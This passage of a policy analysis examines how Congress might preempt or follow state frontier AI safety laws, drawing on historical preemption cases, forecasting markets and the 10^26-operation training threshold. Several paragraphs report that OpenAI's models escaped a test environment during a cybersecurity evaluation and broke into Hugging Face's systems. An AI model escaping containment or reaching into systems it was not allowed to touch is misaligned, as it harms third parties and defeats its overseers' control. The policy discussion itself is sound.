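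McCann, Shipan and Volden (2015), in *Top-Down Federalism*, studied influence in the other direction, testing whether hearings and bills in Congress led states to restrict smoking between 1975 and 2000. Activity in Congress had no overall effect the following year. But in states whose legislatures meet regularly, pay their members well and employ large staffs, one extra four-day hearing raised the odds of a new restriction on smoking in restaurants by about half. In states with part-time, poorly staffed legislatures, an extra hearing lowered those odds by about 30%, perhaps because legislators expected Congress to deal with the problem.

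The result covers only smoking, but it suggests that debate in Congress could lead to more state AI laws before it leads to a federal one. The researchers give California, which passed the first frontier AI law, and Michigan, which has a bill pending, as examples of states with well-staffed legislatures. Data breach legislation followed a similar course. Congress held at least four hearings in 2005, and nineteen more states passed laws the next year.

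Congress has overridden states many times. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, cites a federal commission that counted 27 new mandates on states and preemptions of their laws in the 1950s, 47 in the 1960s and 100 in the 1980s. Zimmerman (2016), in *Innovative Congressional Minimum Standards Preemption Statutes*, puts the total at more than seven hundred preemption statutes. But nobody has a matching count of the subjects on which states acted and Congress did nothing, so these totals can't show how long federal law typically takes to follow state law.

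### Is there a best moment for a federal law?

Fu and Phillips-Robins propose a "sweet spot" for federal action, after conflicting state laws have begun to multiply and before they are entrenched. Their examples are mainly car emissions and nutrition labels. The other cases allow a wider test:

| Subject | When Congress acted or came close | States with laws at the time | Federal statute? |
|---|---|---|---|
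| Car emissions | 1965 to 1967 | 1 with exhaust limits, others preparing them | Yes |
| Plant closings | 1988 | 3 | Yes |
| Commercial email | 2003 | About 36 | Yes |
| Genetically modified food | 2016 | 1 in force, 2 waiting for other states | Yes |
| Recombinant DNA | 1977 to 1978 | 2, and several cities | No |
| Data breaches | 2005 to 2008 | 9, rising to 42 | No |
| Greenhouse gases | 2009 to 2010 | 29 with renewable power quotas, fewer with emission caps | No |
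| Consumer privacy | 2022 | 5 | No |
| Intimate images | 2025 | 49 | Yes |

The first half of the claim holds only if "conflicting laws" includes laws that companies expect states to pass. Congress acted on cars and modified food when only one state had a rule in force. The three state plant-closing laws didn't conflict, and employers opposed a federal one. Most states already had email laws when Congress acted, but these barely conflicted until California passed its opt-in rule.

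A bigger problem is that federal bills on recombinant DNA, climate and data breaches all failed, even though they came up while state rules were spreading. So the right moment at best makes a federal law possible without making it likely. That moment is also hard to identify in advance, because Fu and Phillips-Robins don't say how many state laws count as entrenched.

Their second condition is more accurate if it applies only to federal ceilings, which stop states from setting stricter rules. It fits the data breach bills, many of which would have displaced state laws, but not the act on intimate images, which left the laws of 49 states in place.

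By this test, frontier AI is still at an early stage. Only three states have frontier safety laws, and two of those laws had not taken effect by early December 2026. The laws also don't conflict much. CSIS found that the strictest state proposals had failed to gain support, while modest ones close to what companies already did had become law. So the pressure on companies comes mostly from what states might do next.

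In 2026 Governor Newsom signed two more California bills, according to IAPP. One requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and the other sets up a register of AI auditors. A state's members of Congress may have more reason to defend its rules once agencies and auditors have a stake in them.

### How AI might differ

A federal safety law for frontier AI would bind very few companies. That should make agreement easier than it was on plant closings, where larger employers across the economy faced a new duty, or on climate, where whole states depended on coal. But these companies are rich enough to pay lobbyists to block a bill they dislike, and to comply with several state laws while they wait for a federal bill they prefer.

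Rapid technical progress can change minds quickly. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes a marked shift in the debate after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyberattack and defence. The shift was most visible among Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI and trying to preempt state safety laws. But rapid progress also gives legislators a reason to hesitate, since a technical threshold they write into a statute may soon be out of date.

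A serious accident could push Congress to act sooner. Fu and Phillips-Robins point out that Congress created the federal aviation agency in 1958 after a series of fatal mid-air crashes. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, argues that Congress can move very fast when its leaders want to, as it did on Covid relief in 2020. But an emergency can also delay other legislation. The pandemic interrupted work on that year's defence bill, which did not become law until January 1, 2021.

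But past incidents, such as the ChoicePoint breach in 2005 and the Target breach years later, have often led to hearings and bills without a law. In July 2026, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two months later, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was a fairly weak one on electricity costs. An incident that killed people might well have more effect than one that damaged a company's servers.

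Democrats won those elections and are due to control both chambers from January 2027, with a Republican president until 2029. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the change to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but thinks it could bring a federal standard. Divided government doesn't rule out a federal law. Reagan let the plant-closing act become law when Democrats controlled Congress, and Obama signed the food-labelling act when Republicans did. Each president either disliked the bill less than a veto fight or had no strong objection to it. But to sign an AI bill that left state laws alone, President Trump would have to give up something he has repeatedly demanded.

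Democrats will need Republican votes to meet the Senate's sixty-vote rule, as well as the president's signature. Some Republicans may be willing. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have proposed requiring developers to submit their most advanced models for testing before release, according to Fortune (2026). In 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, withdrew her support for a compromise on the AI moratorium. She said states should be free to protect people until Congress passed its own laws on children's safety and privacy, the Carnegie Endowment reports. But she wanted those federal laws to override state ones.

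### What forecasters expected

In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) reported in September that members of Congress had become more willing to regulate AI but might not do so quickly. Forecasting sites publish numerical forecasts about federal AI legislation, but each question defines a federal AI law differently.

Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* is among the broadest questions, since an executive order would count. According to Manifold's copy of the question, the law or order must impose at least one new safety requirement on a private company that develops or deploys AI models.

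The betting site Polymarket runs a market on a narrower question. According to Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*, which tracks the market, a law would count if it banned creating or releasing particular systems, limited training or use, or required human oversight. A law that only made developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents would probably not qualify. Miller (2026), in *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027*, gives a later price for the same bet.

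Manifold's play-money market *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* covers only preemption. Under its rules, a law that penalised states for regulating AI would count, whether or not it also contained federal safety rules. The fourth question in the table comes from Metaculus' *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting* (2025).

| Question | Date of forecast | Probability | Source |
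|---|---|---|---|
| Will Congress or the president adopt an AI safety law or order in 2026? | Late July 2026 | 21% | Metaculus |
| "U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?" | April 25, 2026 | 27% | Orrery |
| The same | May 30, 2026 | 13% | Miller |
| "Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?" | November 2025 | 38% | Manifold |
| The same | March 2026 | 24% | Manifold |
| Will a federal law, regulation or order require safety checks for AI models before January 20, 2029? | November 2025 | 25% | Metaculus |

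All of these forecasts were made before the November elections, and all but one before the FRONTIER Act. Some also reflect the views of very few people. The Polymarket bet had attracted only about $99,000 by the end of May, so a few traders could have moved the price.

Earlier forecasts of a federal AI law are also a reason for caution. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Will the US pass a federal bill on AI regulation* gave a 65% chance of one by the end of that year, based on just 25 forecasters. By November the chance had fallen to 1%. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation* also ended at 1%, and no qualifying law passed. Congress did pass the Take It Down Act that year, but under RAND's question it counted as a law about publishing images, not about AI systems.

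Only the 2029 question covers a long enough period to compare with the historical estimate. Its 25% forecast is for a little over three years, but it counts regulations and executive orders as well as statutes, so it is not obviously more optimistic than a 25% chance of a statute within five years. Since then, members of both parties have introduced detailed bills, and the White House has taken more interest in safety. These changes justify a somewhat higher estimate, perhaps 30% to 50% for a general frontier safety statute by September 2030. That range is a judgement, and it is not higher mainly because of the dispute over preemption.

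## How strict the federal rules were and how long they lasted

Congress could pass a frontier AI law soon and still require less of developers than California does. Its laws on commercial email and genetically modified food were weaker than those of the strictest states. But on car emissions, it matched California's limits and then set much stricter ones.

### Federal laws and the strictest state rules

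| Federal law | Strictest state rule then in force | Federal rule by comparison | Can states be stricter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car exhaust, 1965 act and 1967 ban | California's limits for 1966 models | About equal | Only California |
| Car exhaust, 1970 | California's limits for 1970 models | Much stricter | Only California |
| Plant closings, 1988 | Maine's and Wisconsin's notice laws | Far larger penalties, but no severance pay and fewer small closings | Yes |
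| Commercial email, 2003 | Delaware's opt-in rule | Weaker | Only on false or deceptive email |
| Modified food, 2016 | Vermont's labels | Weaker | No |
| Intimate images, 2025 | State laws aimed mainly at the person who posts | Adds a duty on platforms to remove images | Yes |

Internet taxes are missing because Congress did not replace the state rules with a federal one. Nutrition labels are missing because the pressure on Congress came mainly from bills in many states, so there is no single leading law to compare.

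Strictness matters less when the federal law is a floor, because states can keep stronger rules. The plant-closing act required no severance pay, but workers in Maine kept the severance pay their state required. A weak floor may disappoint campaigners, but only a weak ceiling takes away existing state protections. Even a weak ceiling can still help people in states with no rule of their own, as the email act did.

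The table covers only bills that passed, so it leaves out the 2022 privacy bill that California's leaders helped stop. It may therefore understate how often Congress considers weakening a leading state's rule.

### Why some laws were stricter

One possible explanation is that the side that needs a law more has to concede more to get it. Food companies wanted national nutrition labels in 1990 and accepted strict ones. The 1970 Clean Air Act fits this explanation worst. Carmakers needed nothing more from Congress by then, so campaigners should have had to settle for a weak law, but they got a very strict one. The email act also fits poorly, because marketers badly needed a law before January 2004 and still got a weak one. The side that needs a law seems to make concessions only when its opponents are willing to hold out, and in 2003 hardly anyone in Congress was.

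The first state to pass a rule might also be able to protect it if the state has enough votes in Congress. California's members won an exception in 1967, while Vermont, with one seat in the House, lost its labeling law in 2016. The email act is again the worst fit. California had the largest delegation in the House, yet only five representatives voted against the 2003 bill that overrode its law. The standards the delegation defended in 1967 were ones carmakers already met, whereas the opt-in email rule had not yet protected anybody when Congress overrode it, and most of the delegation did not try to save it.

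Deadlines are a third possible explanation. When a state rule is about to take effect, Congress has little time to bargain, and the rule has had little time to win defenders. That should favour industry, as it did on email and modified food. Plant closings fit this explanation worst, because no new state rule was about to take effect in 1988 and the date that mattered, the November election, helped the unions. A deadline seems to hurt whichever side would suffer if it were missed.

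None of the three explanations works alone. The stricter and weaker ceilings also differ in how much experience people had with the state rule. Carmakers had been selling cars that met California's limits before Congress banned other states from setting their own. People had far less experience of Vermont's food labels and the two opt-in email rules, so few would have missed them. With only six laws to explain, however, someone who tried hard enough could make almost any pattern fit.

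### Four forms of lock-in

A state's special status can last, as it has in car regulation. The 1967 exception depends on a date long past, so no other state can ever qualify for it, regardless of its air quality or the skill of its regulators.

Congress has barely changed the thresholds in its plant-closing law since it set them in 1988, although they exempt most mass layoffs. The thresholds stay in force without a new vote, and opponents can block a change by keeping a bill from getting sixty votes in the Senate.

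The internet tax law began as a temporary ban and later became permanent. Each time the ban was about to expire, members of Congress could extend it or risk being blamed for new charges on voters' internet bills. Extending it was easier, especially as part of a funding bill that had to pass anyway.

States can settle a question without any federal law by copying each other's definitions, as they have with privacy. Most state privacy laws started from Virginia's text, and no single legislature can now change the common version. A state that departs from it also risks looking hostile to business, as Vermont's governor warned in 2024.

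### How settled arrangements come undone

Other arrangements that looked settled did not last. The National Institutes of Health exempted much of recombinant DNA research from its guidelines five years after issuing them. EPA withdrew its finding on greenhouse gases after sixteen years. The states that had kept their old internet taxes lost them in 2020, and Congress cancelled a California car waiver in 2025.

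In the first three examples, officials or a simple majority in Congress reversed an agency's decision, and the underlying statute, if there was one, stayed the same. The internet tax example is different because Congress removed a protection it had written into law. But only six or seven states still relied on that protection, so senators from the others had little reason to defend it.

This unevenness can leave states barred from regulating even where there is no federal rule. *Null Preemption* (Nash 2010) examines this situation, and its main example is greenhouse gases from cars in the 2000s. EPA argued that it had no authority to limit them, while courts held that states could not do so without a waiver, which EPA then refused. Something similar could happen again now that EPA has repealed its greenhouse gas limits for vehicles, because the 1967 ban on state standards is still in place.

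Nash argues that such gaps are rarely justified. Federal officials may have good reasons to think no regulation is best, but they need a further reason to stop states from regulating. They might have one if state rules imposed heavy costs on other states and a national rule would cost more than it was worth. To prevent accidental gaps, Congress could write default rules that apply until an agency acts, or postpone preemption until the agency issues regulations.

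### Two levels of government as insurance

William Buzbee, the legal scholar who wrote about preemption in the climate bills, makes a broader case for letting states and the federal government regulate the same risks. A federal agency may misjudge a danger, defer too much to the companies it regulates or fail to update its rules. A new administration may reverse a rule that works. Some states can step in if they have kept their powers, but a federal ceiling prevents this, so protection depends on federal officials getting the rule right and continuing to enforce it.

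If federal regulation of some risk has a 30% chance of failing over a decade and state regulation has a 40% chance, the chance that both fail is 12%, assuming the failures are independent. In practice they are not fully independent, because the same companies lobby both levels of government and both rely on much the same evidence. Still, states have sometimes filled federal gaps. California and the north-eastern states kept their carbon trading schemes after the federal climate bill failed, and New York raised its notice period for layoffs to ninety days without waiting for Congress.

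The reply to Buzbee is that overlapping powers raise costs and make the rules less predictable. If one regulator has a 10% chance of changing its rules in any year, four independent regulators have a 34% chance that at least one of them will. So although overlap makes it less likely that nobody regulates, it also makes companies more likely to have to redo their plans, which is expensive for firms that design products years ahead, as carmakers do. Needing another government's approval also adds delay, as it did with California's waivers.

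The value of having a second regulator as a backup depends on the risk. A gap in email rules means more spam until Congress corrects it, but a gap in rules on catastrophic risk could do damage that no later law would repair. That justifies accepting a greater regulatory burden to keep a second regulator.

Bullock (2025) uses the history of electricity regulation in *AI Federalism* to argue that governments should divide authority over a new technology gradually. Early power stations supplied customers no more than a few miles away, so cities did most of the regulating. States began to take over in 1907. In 1935, after courts had struck down state rules on electricity sold across state lines, Congress gave a federal commission power over interstate wholesale sales and left retail sales to the states. Nobody could have drawn that line in the 1880s, so Bullock wants Congress to displace only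 narrow, well-understood kinds of state AI law and to match each one with a federal policy.

Bullock also concedes that regulating a new technology too early can lock in bad rules, which strengthens the case for preempting states early. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) calls this an "evidence dilemma" because governments may entrench policies that don't work if they act too soon, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait.

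### The computing threshold

The legal definition of a frontier model could become another case of lock-in. California, New York, Illinois and the federal draft of June 2026 all use the same threshold of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training. CSIS suggests that the state laws could serve as a blueprint for a federal one, which would spread the threshold further.

The number may already be too high. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed this in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and credited rapid progress in training methods.

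The result depends partly on what counts as training. Under SB 53, developers must count the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. Future of Privacy Forum found that the June draft's definition largely matched those in the state laws. Anthropic's figure also includes the later stages, according to a clarification relayed by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Omitted training therefore does not explain why the models fall below the threshold.

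Kaplan wrote only about most models, and a commenter on backslashN's post noted that Anthropic's largest may well exceed the threshold. One such model is enough to make a company a frontier developer, so Anthropic would still need a safety framework. But it would not have to publish the required report for its smaller models, however capable. A rival that matched the capabilities of those models without ever exceeding the threshold would have no frontier duties.

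If training methods keep improving, a fixed number catches less each year. Suppose a dangerous ability takes *C*<sub>0</sub> operations to produce today, and better methods divide that amount by *g* every year. After *t* years it takes

*C*<sub>t</sub> = *C*<sub>0</sub> / *g*<sup>*t*</sup>

If *C*<sub>0</sub> is 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> and *g* is 3, a model with this ability is well above the threshold today. A year later it takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which no longer exceeds the threshold, and after three years it takes about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The rate is only an illustration, but any steady improvement would eventually bring the model below the threshold.

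Legislators expected the definition to need revision, but they gave different people the power to revise it:

| Law or bill | How the number can change |
|---|---|
| California SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | A state agency would have updated the definition by regulation every year |
| California SB 53 | A state department recommends changes every year, and the legislature decides |
| New York RAISE Act | The legislature can amend it. The financial regulator can write rules, but perhaps not change the number |
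| Federal draft, June 2026 | A federal official would recommend changes every year from 2028, apparently leaving the decision to Congress |

SB 53 originally let the state's attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered. Amendments replaced that power with the yearly report, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The report's recommendations take effect only if legislators pass a bill. The first report is due by January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

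Replacing the number with a better measure is difficult. Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without improving its *pretraining loss*, which measures how well it predicted text before that stage. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. Anthropic proposes judging finished models by their abilities, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they contribute to building new AI.

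But the California Legislature told the department to consider whether developers can know before training begins if the law will cover them. A company can plan how much computing it will use before training a model, but it can't test the model until it exists. The department must also consider how easily outsiders can verify the measure, and computing does less well on this criterion. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of how much computing Anthropic used had typically been too high.

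### The same number under a floor and a ceiling

If Congress copied the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations into a federal floor, a state could still choose a lower one. California, for example, could cover models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and other states could wait to see whether the extra reports were useful. Developers would have to track more than one threshold, but a company that followed the lowest would satisfy them all.

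When federal law sets a ceiling, the effect depends on how much state law Congress displaces. The June draft would have barred state laws specifically regulating the development of "any artificial intelligence model", including models too small for the federal duties. A model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations could therefore have escaped both state and federal frontier rules. Nash lists preemption that covers more than the federal regulation does as one of the ways that gaps arise.

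*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, an essay defending the draft, argues that critics exaggerated the ban's reach because it would have covered developing models, which only a few companies do at the frontier, and not the far more common work of building products from them. That is a good answer to concerns about state laws on chatbots or hiring software, but not to concerns about state laws that set a lower threshold for training models, which the ban would have covered. States could have regulated models after release, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), but by then a developer may have been using a model internally for months.

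The July bill's ban is narrower but would probably have the same effect here, since a lower state threshold would impose new reporting or audit duties on developers.

Definitions other than the computing threshold can also miss important events. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The computing threshold may not have been the reason. Future of Privacy Forum notes that the June draft, unlike the state laws, did not require actual harm before an incident became reportable. Copying the state definition into federal law would have weakened the federal rule on that point.

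California is already considering changes well beyond a new number. In November 2026, fourteen months after Newsom signed SB 53, a state report recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, power to order an emergency shutdown, and limits on AI that designs its own successors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Some of these proposals may never become law. The state could try them under a federal floor, but a broad ceiling could block many of them, even if Congress had no equivalent ready.

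### What a three-year sunset would change

The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan said the three-year limit on the June draft's ban on state laws would force Congress to "remain engaged". But DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) points out that the draft's main duties on frontier developers would have ended after three years too. What a sunset clause does depends on which parts of a law it covers:

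| | Federal duties expire | Federal duties continue |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on state laws expires | State laws apply again, and other states have no rule | The ceiling becomes a floor |
| Ban on state laws continues | Nobody regulates | The ceiling stays until Congress amends it |

The June draft belongs in the top left of the table and the July bill, which has no end date, in the bottom right. Under the July bill, anyone who wanted Congress to lower the threshold would have to find sixty votes in the Senate. Under the June draft, companies would have had a reason to return to Congress to keep state laws from coming back, and so would safety groups, who would have wanted to keep federal duties in states that had none of their own.

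A fixed threshold could still become outdated within three years. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a threshold that was right in early 2027 would be 27 times too high by early 2030. Congress would have received yearly recommendations on the definition by then and could change the threshold when it renewed the law, but it might change only the expiry date.

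A law that ended only the ban would put more pressure on the companies. If Congress did nothing, the federal duties would remain and states could set a lower threshold, so companies that wanted a single national threshold would have to offer something in return.
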